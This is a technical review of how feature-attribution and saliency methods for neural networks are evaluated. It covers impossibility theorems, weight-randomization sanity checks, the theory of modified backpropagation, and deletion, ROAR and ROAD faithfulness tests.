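A loan applicant might want advice that works and advice that doesn't change completely for another applicant with almost the same record. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some continuous functions no attribution method can provide both. The theorem does not assume completeness or linearity.

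An attribution method is recourse sensitive if its scores point in a direction that would achieve the user's goal whenever the user can reach it. A method is robust if its scores change continuously with the input. Take $f(x)=x^2$, and suppose the user wants to raise the output by 0.5 and can move $x$ by at most 1. Moving right works when $x\ge-0.25$, and moving left works when $x\le0.25$. A recourse sensitive score must therefore be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. If the score is also continuous, it must equal zero somewhere between those points. A zero score gives the user no direction, even though moving either way would work there, so no method can be both recourse sensitive and robust for this function.

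SmoothGrad fails in just this way. Its expected score for $x^2$ is $2x$, which is zero at $x=0$.

Fokkema and colleagues give a practical version of the problem. A website accepts a profile picture only if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background is large enough. When the two are equally bright, the website rejects the picture, and the user could fix it by darkening the background. Yet the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients give every pixel a score of zero. LIME and SHAP also produced flat maps, and a user who followed them would not have changed the contrast.

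The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies at any input when the class of networks is rich enough, whereas the conflict between recourse and robustness arises only near inputs where the best advice switches direction. Fokkema and colleagues still expect such inputs in most non-trivial models. They say that recourse should take priority over robustness, which seems right, since consistent advice is of little value if it doesn't work. There is a practical reason to demand robustness, because small changes to an input can greatly alter the attribution maps of some trained networks, but a method can't always be robust and still give usable advice.

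There are ways around the theorem. A method could report all the directions that work instead of choosing one, so the user at $x=0$ would learn that both left and right work. It could also explain the decision using a more abstract feature, such as the contrast between person and background. If the acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set, pointing to the nearest acceptable input is both recourse sensitive and robust. A linear classifier satisfies this condition, but few deep networks are likely to.

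A related conflict arises when developers retrain a model. If two features are strongly correlated, models that predict equally well may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can then be faithful, stable and complete at once, where a complete ranking leaves no pair of features undecided. For example, if one model relies more on income and an equally good one relies more on debt, a single ranking for both must either be wrong about one model or leave the two features tied.

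### Using models that need no separate explanation

Rudin (2018) goes furthest, arguing in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that when the stakes are high, developers should stop attaching explanations to opaque models and build models that people can understand directly. Her main reason is that an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would equal the original model, which would then be unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, users do not know which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

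Even high agreement may not be enough. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and concluded that the tool depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may instead depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. This is the reverse of the credit-scoring example from Potyka and colleagues, in which an imitation concealed a network's use of ethnicity. Saliency maps have a different weakness. They show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky for which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

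An attribution can be correct without imitating the whole network, so the claim that explanations must be wrong goes too far. In the saturation example, the output did rise by 1 between the baseline and the input, even though that fact leaves out most of the function. The impossibility theorems support the more careful claim that a correct statement about one aspect of a network may reveal nothing about the aspect on which a decision depends.

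Her alternative, where available, avoids this problem. CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of rules, produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A reader can answer counterfactual questions from the rules alone, without attribution scores. For example, a 22-year-old with two prior offences can see that the prediction would be different at 24.

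Rudin also gives a reason to expect such models in other fields. Limited data often permit many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls a Rashomon set, and a large and varied set probably contains one that people can understand. The abundance of models that makes feature rankings unstable in *The Attribution Impossibility* therefore helps someone who is free to choose the model. The argument is plausible but not a proof, and Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models may be hard to find and need expert knowledge to build.

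The evidence is strongest for records with meaningful features, such as age or number of prior offences. For images, Rudin points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with learned examples, such as a typical sparrow's head. These networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are derived from, and the comparison is part of the calculation. But deep layers still compute the similarity, so a person can see which two patches the network matched but not why they scored as similar. None of her examples involves a large language model.

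Her policy proposal allows for such limits, since it would forbid an opaque model in certain high-stakes decisions only when an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are, so that others could judge whether the loss of transparency was worthwhile.

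## The case for judging explanations by tests on trained networks

The impossibility theorems cover every network in a large class, including many that nobody would train. Experimentalists prefer to test the methods on real networks. Since they have no correct scores to compare explanations with, their best-known test requires only that a network's explanations change when someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, motivate the test with an edge detector, a program that highlights sharp changes of brightness in a picture. An edge detector uses no network or training data, yet its output looks so much like some saliency maps that someone who judges maps by eye could mistake one for the other.

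### Randomizing the weights and the labels

For the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the learned weights in two ways. In cascading randomization, they started with the layer nearest the output and continued toward the input until no trained layer remained. They also randomized one layer at a time while keeping the others trained. This second version shows which layers a method depends on.

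In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

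They ran the tests on Inception v3, a large network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Some of the small networks were fully connected, and others were convolutional, which means that they apply the same small sets of weights, called filters, to every patch of the image. Four numbers measured how similar two maps were:

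- the rank correlation of the scores;
- the rank correlation of their absolute values;
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch;
- the correlation between summaries of the directions of the edges in each map.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

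Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results when Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's layers. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the absolute scores stayed similar to the original ones. But the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Multiplying by the input explains both findings. Take four pixels with values $(0,0,5,5)$. If the gradient is $(1,-2,1,-1)$ before randomization and $(2,1,-1,2)$ after it, the products are $(0,0,5,-5)$ and $(0,0,-5,10)$. The same two pixels have nonzero scores in both maps, but their signs are reversed.

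So the judgment of Integrated Gradients depends on whether one keeps the signs. Sundararajan and Taly made this point in *A Note about* (2018), a reply to an earlier version of the work. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that multiplying by the input carries the input's patterns into the map, and that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text.

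### Why guided backpropagation copies the image

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) worked out the effect of discarding negative signals at each ReLU, as guided backpropagation does, in a convolutional network with random weights.

A small example contains the main idea. A filter $w$ responds to an image patch $y$ only if $w\cdot y>0$, and only filters that respond send a signal back. Let the patch be $(1,0)$, and let there be eight filters, two in each of the directions $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. One filter of each pair feeds the output with weight $+1$ and the other with weight $-1$. The patch activates the four filters in the first two directions. The gradient adds them up with their weights:

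$$(1,1)-(1,1)+(1,-1)-(1,-1)=(0,0).$$

Guided backpropagation leaves out the negative terms:

$$(1,1)+(1,-1)=(2,0).$$

This is the patch itself, doubled. The map contains a copy of the image even though the network has learned nothing.

With random filters, the cancellation is imperfect and the gradient returns noise. Nie and colleagues prove that, in a random three-layer convolutional network with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image for every class. Smaller filters reduce the number needed. If each covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, roughly a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, each unit takes the whole image as input, so recovering the image requires far more units. Even with 70,000 units, the maps were worse than those from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

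In a trained network, the map recovers only part of the image. The filters respond to edges and other learned patterns, so the map keeps the patches that contain them and drops plain background. This makes it look as if the method had found the object. Nie and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For 10,000 images, they compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes, and the guided maps differed much less than the gradient maps did. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The guided map hardly changed, although the gradient map changed a great deal.

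They then kept the trained convolutional layers and randomized the fully connected layers above them. The guided maps looked almost the same. This was effectively a weight randomization test, and it appeared in May 2018, five months before *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

The two results were closer in time than those dates suggest. Adebayo and colleagues had presented a workshop version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), at that spring's ICLR conference, reporting that networks with random weights give explanations similar to those of trained networks. Papers from 2016 and 2017, including the one that introduced Grad-CAM, had already reported that guided maps barely depend on the class. The theory therefore explained a known oddity and predicted the failure under randomization at about the time others were measuring it.

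The theoretical paper was more accurate than the experiment on one detail. Nie and colleagues found that randomizing the first convolutional layer blurs the guided map, while Adebayo and colleagues reported no change, whichever layers they randomized. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) later confirmed that a bug in the code behind Adebayo and colleagues' result had left the maps identical when early layers were randomized.

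### Backward rules that forget the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found that many more methods fail, and they explained why with a theorem about matrices. Several kinds of modified backpropagation divide a unit's score among the units that feed it in proportion to their positive contributions alone. Deep Taylor does this in most layers, and so does LRP-$\alpha\beta$ with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$. The final scores are then a product

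$$a = Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_k\,v,$$

where $v$ is the list of scores that arrives at layer $k$ from the layers above, and every entry of every matrix $Z_l$ is zero or positive. Suppose each layer has two units and the same matrix:

$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.3\\0.4&0.7\end{pmatrix},\quad Z^2=\begin{pmatrix}0.48&0.39\\0.52&0.61\end{pmatrix},\quad Z^3=\begin{pmatrix}0.444&0.417\\0.556&0.583\end{pmatrix}.$$

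If the upper layers put all the score for "cat" on the first unit and all the score for "dog" on the second, the left column is the map for "cat" and the right column is the map for "dog". Each layer shrinks the gap between the columns to three tenths of its size, so after six layers it is below 0.001. In the limit both columns are $(3/7,\,4/7)$ and the matrix has rank one, so it turns every $v$ into a multiple of the same map. Software rescales maps before displaying them, which removes even this difference, so the upper layers, which decide between cat and dog, no longer affect the picture.

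Matrices with negative entries do not always behave this way. Multiplying by $\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ rotates every vector by 45 degrees and stretches it, so the maps for "cat" and "dog" stay at right angles after any number of layers.

The theorem of Sixt and colleagues allows a different matrix in each layer, provided that the matrices converge to one with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Because the theorem concerns infinite products, they measured how far real networks converge. They sent pairs of random vectors backwards through two large networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a six-layer network, then computed the cosine of the angle between the results. The cosine reached at least 0.99 for nearly every modified rule. In VGG-16, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were practically identical.

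Two methods, LRP-$\epsilon$ and DeepLIFT, did not converge. LRP-$\epsilon$ is equivalent to gradient times input in these networks, so it keeps the negative entries. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative scores feed into each other. According to the theory, DeepLIFT should converge without this mixing, and it did when Sixt and colleagues built that version. This result is better evidence for the theory than its explanation of known failures, because nobody had tried that version and the prediction could have been wrong.

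The unified theories match the test results less well. Deng and colleagues fault LRP-$\alpha\beta$ and Deep Taylor, which fail the tests, and approve DeepLIFT, which passes, but they also fault Grad-CAM, which passes. The sensitivity axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues use against the gradient, which passes, counts equally against guided backpropagation, which fails, so it can't distinguish the two. Han and colleagues exclude Grad-CAM as possibly independent of the model, but Adebayo and colleagues saw its maps change when they randomized the network's weights. The correct predictions came from analysing what one backward rule does to a signal, with little help from general axioms for dividing credit.

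### The alignment account

Nie and colleagues explain guided backpropagation, and Sixt and colleagues explain rules built from non-negative matrices, but the two kinds of method produce maps that look much alike. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer one explanation for both in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They define a negative filtering rule as a backward rule that deletes terms so that the signal aligns more closely with the layer's activations. ReLU activations are never negative, so deleting negative terms always has this effect. Guided backpropagation is a negative filtering rule, and so are the main rules of Deep Taylor and of LRP-$\alpha\beta$ with $\beta=0$.

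They measure alignment by the cosine between the map $a$ and the input,

$$\frac{a\cdot x}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert},$$

and prove that, in a random network with one hidden layer and enough filters, every negative filtering rule approximately returns the input. Random weights do not disturb this process, which is why the maps survive randomization. The result of Nie and colleagues becomes a special case, since it requires normally distributed weights and the new theorem needs only weights that favour no direction.

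Zheng and colleagues conclude that such a map shows the input information used in the decision, and does not score the pixels. On that reading, the maps are still useful for some purposes. But if the maps for "cat" and "dog" are the same, they can at most show what reached the part of the network that chooses, not why it chose "cat". The proof also covers only a shallow random network, so its extension to deep trained networks rests on experiments. Because the proof appeared seven years after the tests, the theory's wider scope helps to explain results more than to predict them, although Zheng and colleagues do report new predictions that fitted their experiments better than those of the earlier theories.

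### Failures that may be the fault of the task

A method that is sensitive to weights can still fail the weight test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A trained network's map should highlight the digit, and a random network's map may highlight it too because there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps then agree because of what is in the image. ImageNet photographs often show one centred object, so they may have the same problem.

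Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network must ignore part of what a random network's explanation would highlight. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label always came from a fixed group of five classes that included espresso. A network trained on these pairs reached an accuracy of about 0.77. Guided backpropagation passes the test on this task because its map for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while its map for a random network highlighted both photographs. The gradient behaved the same way.

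The experiment refutes the claim that guided maps never depend on the weights, but it does not refute the theory. Nie and colleagues expect training to change which patches survive the convolutional layers, and a network trained to ignore baboons could filter them out there. Yona and Greenfeld compared differently trained networks, not maps for two classes from the same network, which is where the theory predicts failure. Their evidence also consists of example maps that they judged by eye.

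### Noise that passes and structure that should survive

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022, final version 2023), Binder, Weber and colleagues object to using the randomization test to rank attribution methods. They compared methods on three large networks and 1,000 ImageNet images. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly under randomization, but clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in a deletion test. Deletion tests also have faults, so this conflict alone does not show which test is wrong. Binder and colleagues give two reasons to suspect the randomization test.

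One is that noise gets an excellent score. The part of SSIM that compares patterns is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Identical maps give 1. Two maps of independent random numbers have a covariance of about zero, so the fraction is close to zero too, the very result that the test treats as success. A method that ignored the network and printed random numbers would pass easily. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of the gradient's good score may come from its noisiness.

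The other reason is that some of the map ought to survive randomization. Write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ is the upper part that the experimenter randomizes. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, neither does the whole network, whatever $g$ is, so a faithful map must give that pixel zero both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit adds two equally numerous groups of activations with random weights, and the activations in one group are ten times as large as those in the other. When the weighted sum of the large activations is positive, the weighted sum of the small ones exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

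Skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, make the problem worse. In ResNet-34, randomizing one late layer left the scores for the 1,000 classes strongly correlated with their old values. Because the output barely changed, a faithful explanation should also have changed very little.

These arguments are convincing against using the randomization test to rank methods, and Binder and colleagues claim no more than that. They accept that explanations must depend on a network's weights, and would use the test only to check whether randomization has an effect. They also suggest ignoring pixels to which the trained layers do not respond, and excluding whatever passes through skip connections. These corrections would have to be adapted to each architecture, so the test would no longer be simple. Their arguments are also a weaker defense of the z-plus rules that Sixt and colleagues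 studied, because those rules gave the same map for two classes of the same network even when no weights were randomized.

Others have revised the procedure by processing the maps differently or by averaging over samples to reduce noise. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, also describes the reverse test, which alters a network without changing its behaviour and counts any change in the map as a fault. A method that outputs random noise would fail this test because its map would change.

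### Random networks as controls

Researchers now routinely run randomization tests when they introduce a method or apply one to a new kind of network, but they have no agreed standard for how much a map should change. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.28 between the maps of trained and random networks on 100 ImageNet images, and takes this as evidence that its method is more than an edge detector. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026), the rank correlation for a steering network falls only to 0.56 after full randomization. The study concludes that the map depends substantially on the trained weights and that the remaining similarity comes from the geometry of the input. That may be right, but a method that largely copies the scene could also produce a correlation of 0.56.

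Passing a randomization test can be uninformative too. *GeoXplain* (2026) randomized Aurora, a weather-forecasting network, and the maps from Integrated Gradients and RISE became almost constant. Any method that measures how a network's output responds to its input would produce flat maps for a random network that barely responds, so this test is easy to pass. *GeoXplain* rightly says that passing is necessary but does not establish scientific validity, and Sarpong and Commey agree.

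*GNN-VIEW* (2026) uses a better design, also on a weather network. It explains 50 random predictions and the 50 with the largest errors, using the trained network and five random ones. It compares the trained network's maps with the random networks' maps, and compares both with the input. The comparison with the input helps reveal whether the maps copy it, which a single correlation between two maps would not show.

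*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such comparisons a formal statistical control. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they had not corrected for testing many regions at once. In the paper's equivalent for neural networks, a language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and a simple classifier was trained on the model's internal activity. The classifier predicted with some success whether a review was favourable, although the language model had learned nothing.

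The paper proposes treating the random network as a null hypothesis. Suppose a saliency map puts 60% of its score on the dog in a photograph, and the user takes this as evidence that the network has learned to recognise dogs. The user could run the same method on 99 random networks of the same design. If 20 of them also put at least 60% on the dog, the chance of a result this high without any learning is about 21%, and the map is poor evidence. Other controls randomize a single block of layers to test whether that block matters, or use a partly trained network to show how much was present before training ended. The paper calls beating such controls a low bar, because several incompatible explanations of one network may all beat them.

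### What a pass or a failure establishes

*Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) introduced SplitLRP, which rewrites a trained network as the difference between two networks with non-negative weights and then applies layer-wise relevance propagation. When Zimmermann and Loho randomized the last three layers of VGG-16, which are fully connected, the rank correlation between the old and new maps was about 1.00, so the maps failed to reflect the change. Someone who knew the theorem of Sixt and colleagues could have predicted this failure from the method's design, since scores that pass through many non-negative matrices lose what the later layers contribute.

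A map can be plausible and stable even when the layers that choose the class have almost no effect on it. With SplitLRP, for example, the highest score fell on the object in 87% of images, against 46% for random scores, and the maps changed less under small alterations of the input than those of any other method in the comparison. However, SplitLRP did worse than random scores in the same benchmark's deletion tests.

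A failure like this rules out using the map to explain why the network chose one class over another, but it does not rule out every use. Sixt and colleagues allow that such maps may be adequate for finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are predictive and a scan contains no competing object. A failure is most convincing when the experimenter has checked that the output changed and has used images in which a trained network should ignore something prominent. Comparing one trained network's maps for two objects in the same photograph meets both conditions without randomizing any weights.

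Passing a randomization test establishes much less than failing one. For $f(x_1,x_2)=2x_1+0.1x_2$, a faulty program could compute the gradient correctly but swap the two scores, giving 0.1 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$. Its scores change whenever the weights do, so it passes every randomization test that the gradient passes, but it ranks the wrong feature as more influential. Detecting that mistake requires changing the features and observing the output.

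## Whether removing features measures faithfulness

A deletion test changes the features and records the output, so it could catch the faulty program that swaps two scores. Researchers disagree about whether it can also show which theory of attribution is right. Deng and colleagues cite such a measure to support their principles. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they did not trust such tests. Han and colleagues found that changing the features in a different way reversed the ranking of methods.

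### Deletion and insertion curves

Suppose that a network computes

$$f = 0.4x_1+0.1x_2+0.5x_3x_4,$$

with the input $(1,1,1,1)$ and the baseline $(0,0,0,0)$. The output is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. To draw a deletion curve, an experimenter sets the features to their baseline values one after another, starting with the highest score, and records the output each time. An insertion curve starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order. The usual summary is the area under the curve, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1. A good ranking should make the output fall early in deletion and rise early in insertion, so a low deletion area and a high insertion area count as success.

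The Shapley values here are 0.4, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.25. Occlusion gives 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, because removing either $x_3$ or $x_4$ destroys their whole interaction. If we break ties by removing $x_3$ before $x_4$, the curves are as follows.

| Method | Order | Outputs in deletion | Area | Outputs in insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | $x_1, x_3, x_4, x_2$ | 1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.325 | 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.9, 1 | 0.55 |
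| Occlusion | $x_3, x_4, x_1, x_2$ | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 0.40 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1 | 0.475 |

Each area is the average height of four straight segments. For the Shapley value in deletion, that is $(0.8+0.35+0.1+0.05)/4=0.325$.

The Shapley value scores best on both tests. Occlusion does worse on the deletion test because it removes $x_4$ second, after removing $x_3$ has already destroyed the interaction. But the lowest possible deletion area is 0.275, from the order $x_3, x_1, x_2, x_4$. This order puts $x_3$ first and $x_4$ last, although the two features are interchangeable. A method that treats interchangeable features alike cannot produce this order, so it cannot achieve the best result on this test.

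### Tests that share a method's definition

Deleting feature $i$ alone lowers the output by $f(x)-f(x_{N\setminus\{i\}})$, which is by definition its occlusion score. Some tests use only single deletions like this. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) examines one that computes the correlation between each pixel's score and the fall in output when only that pixel changes. Occlusion with the same replacement value would get a correlation of exactly 1 on any network, however many times it counted the same interaction. This would not be evidence in favour of occlusion, because the test and the method are the same calculation.

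This identity fails for longer curves, as the Shapley value's win shows, but a method still gains from defining absence the same way the test does. Covert and colleagues saw this on handwritten digits. For linear functions, *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) derives the deletion order that gives the lowest area under the curve. When deleted features are replaced with zero, deleting a feature lowers the output by $w_ix_i$ at that step and every later one, so the area is lowest when features are deleted in descending order of $w_ix_i$. Gradient times input, occlusion, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline all produce that order.

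If the experimenter instead adds random noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each altered feature changes the expected output by $w_i/2$, so the best order depends only on the weights. The noise has a positive average, so altering a feature with a positive weight raises the expected output, and the lowest area comes from altering the features with the smallest weights first. Picard and colleagues conclude that the gradient and SmoothGrad win this version, but their proof has the direction reversed. Even with that corrected, the best order for noise differs from the best order for zeros. If the noise averages zero, the expected output of a linear function does not change, so the test cannot rank the methods.

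### Retraining after removal

Deletion also produces images unlike the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, and the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks of the same design, trained on images altered in this way, reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was therefore still there, and accuracy fell mainly because the altered images were unfamiliar to the original network.

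Their remedy, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), is to compute scores for every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy. The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution method is supposed to be. Hooker and colleagues checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information. They used the worst possible ranking, with the useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held steady until they had removed 75% of the features and started on the informative ones.

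They then ran ROAR on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). They removed 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each condition. As controls they used a random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which depends on the network. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, after they removed 90% of the pixels. Like SmoothGrad, VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad score noisy copies of the image. VarGrad takes the variance of the scores, and squared SmoothGrad squares them before averaging.

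| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients | 69.77 | 64.54 | 82.90 |
| Squared SmoothGrad on the gradient | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
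| VarGrad on the gradient | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking. Hooker and colleagues say this held at every level of removal, but in their figures, guided backpropagation slightly beat the random ranking at 10% removal on all three datasets. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad did best by a wide margin.

Taken at face value, this result counts against the axioms. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness and linearity but did worse than chance, and squaring the scores before averaging them destroys both properties. The two best-known empirical tests also disagree about guided backpropagation. Applying VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad to it produced the lowest accuracies of all on Birdsnap (5.20% and 5.21%), but guided backpropagation fails the randomization test.

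### Objections to retraining

ROAR tests retrained networks, but the attribution scores describe the original one. *GANMEX* (2020) makes this objection and notes that ROAR reveals more about which features matter in the dataset. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are copies of each other and the original network uses only $x_1$. A correct attribution method gives all the credit to $x_1$. When $x_1$ is removed, the retrained network learns to use $x_2$ and loses no accuracy, so ROAR counts the correct attribution as a failure. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that features can be redundant and hope to detect this by a sudden drop in accuracy once more features are removed. That would reveal the redundancy, but not which copy the original network used. Photographs contain a lot of redundancy. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues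 (2022) report a correlation of 0.89 between directly neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10.

Rong and colleagues also found a less obvious fault. The retrained network can learn from the shape of the removed area. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so removing the highlighted pixels leaves a grey patch on the same side. The retrained network can use the patch to classify the picture, so accuracy stays high and the good map scores badly.

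They make this exact with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels are gone, and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The experimenter wants to measure only the first term on the right, which is the information in the pixel values once the mask is known. The second term is the information the mask itself carries about the class. The third term cancels the second only if the mask is hard to infer from the altered image, and blocks of uniform grey make it very easy to infer.

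Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values, to test how much the masks reveal about the class. It reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 85% for a network that saw the full images. This suggests why real methods could do worse than a random ranking in ROAR, since a mask that follows the object may reveal much about the class, while a random mask reveals nothing.

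The top-scoring methods may also benefit from the shape of their masks. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished maps without using the network or the data. Such processing cannot add information about the network, but it often improved the ROAR score, and they traced the improvement to blurry masks. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported the same effect for its own method, whose score rose to match Grad-CAM's after smoothing. A blurry mask removes a pixel along with its neighbours, so the retrained network can't recover the missing value from what is left. Hooker and colleagues observed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. Part of the large gap in the table could therefore come from how the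 removed pixels cluster, but nobody has shown how much.

### Filling the holes more carefully

ROAD ("remove and debias"), the alternative from Rong and colleagues, is designed to make missing pixels hard to detect. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. When neighbours are also missing, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn to spot the averages.

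One problem with the older tests was that their rankings of methods depended on whether the experimenter removed the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring pixels first. Across eight methods on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the two orders was −0.01 when the experimenter filled the removed pixels with a constant colour and retrained the network. With the new filling, it rose to 0.61. The new filling also made retraining almost unnecessary, since the rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903.

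ROAD also ranked the four methods based on Integrated Gradients in almost the opposite order from the one Hooker and colleagues had found on larger photographs. It put the ordinary SmoothGrad version first and the squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad versions last.

ROAD has become a common choice. *H-Sets* (2026) uses it because ordinary deletion creates artefacts and ROAR takes a lot of compute. Agreement between two orders of removal shows that a test is consistent, but a test can rank methods consistently without measuring faithfulness. ROAD's filling also depends on neighbouring values being similar, as they are in images but not in the columns of a credit record. Song and colleagues found that ROAD favours blurry maps too.

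### How unstable the rankings are

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their approach from psychology, where researchers check whether a test is consistent before asking whether it measures the right thing. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and scored five kinds of map on 10,000 test images: the size of the gradient, gradient times input, Deep Taylor, a version of SHAP, and an edge detector. They deleted up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels.

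When the highest-scoring pixels were removed first, gradient times input did best if the average colour replaced them, and SHAP did best if random colours did. When the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first, the edge detector and Deep Taylor did best. An edge detector gives low scores to flat areas such as sky, and painting those areas a uniform colour removes little that the network uses, so the edge detector does well on this version of the test even though its scores don't depend on the network.

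They also asked whether the tests rank the methods in the same way from one image to the next, using Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means the same ranking for every image, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to place. A low alpha is not always the fault of the test, because the best method might really differ between images. But it does mean that a method's average score is a poor guide to the next image, which is the one a user wants explained.

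For SHAP, the drop from deleting the highest-scoring pixels correlated at 0.77 with the drop from deleting the lowest-scoring ones. A large drop is good in the first test and bad in the second, so SHAP tended to do badly in one test on the images where it did well in the other. This is probably because some predictions are easier to disturb than others, whichever pixels the experimenter deletes. Tomsett and colleagues studied a single network and present their results only as proof that such unreliability can happen.

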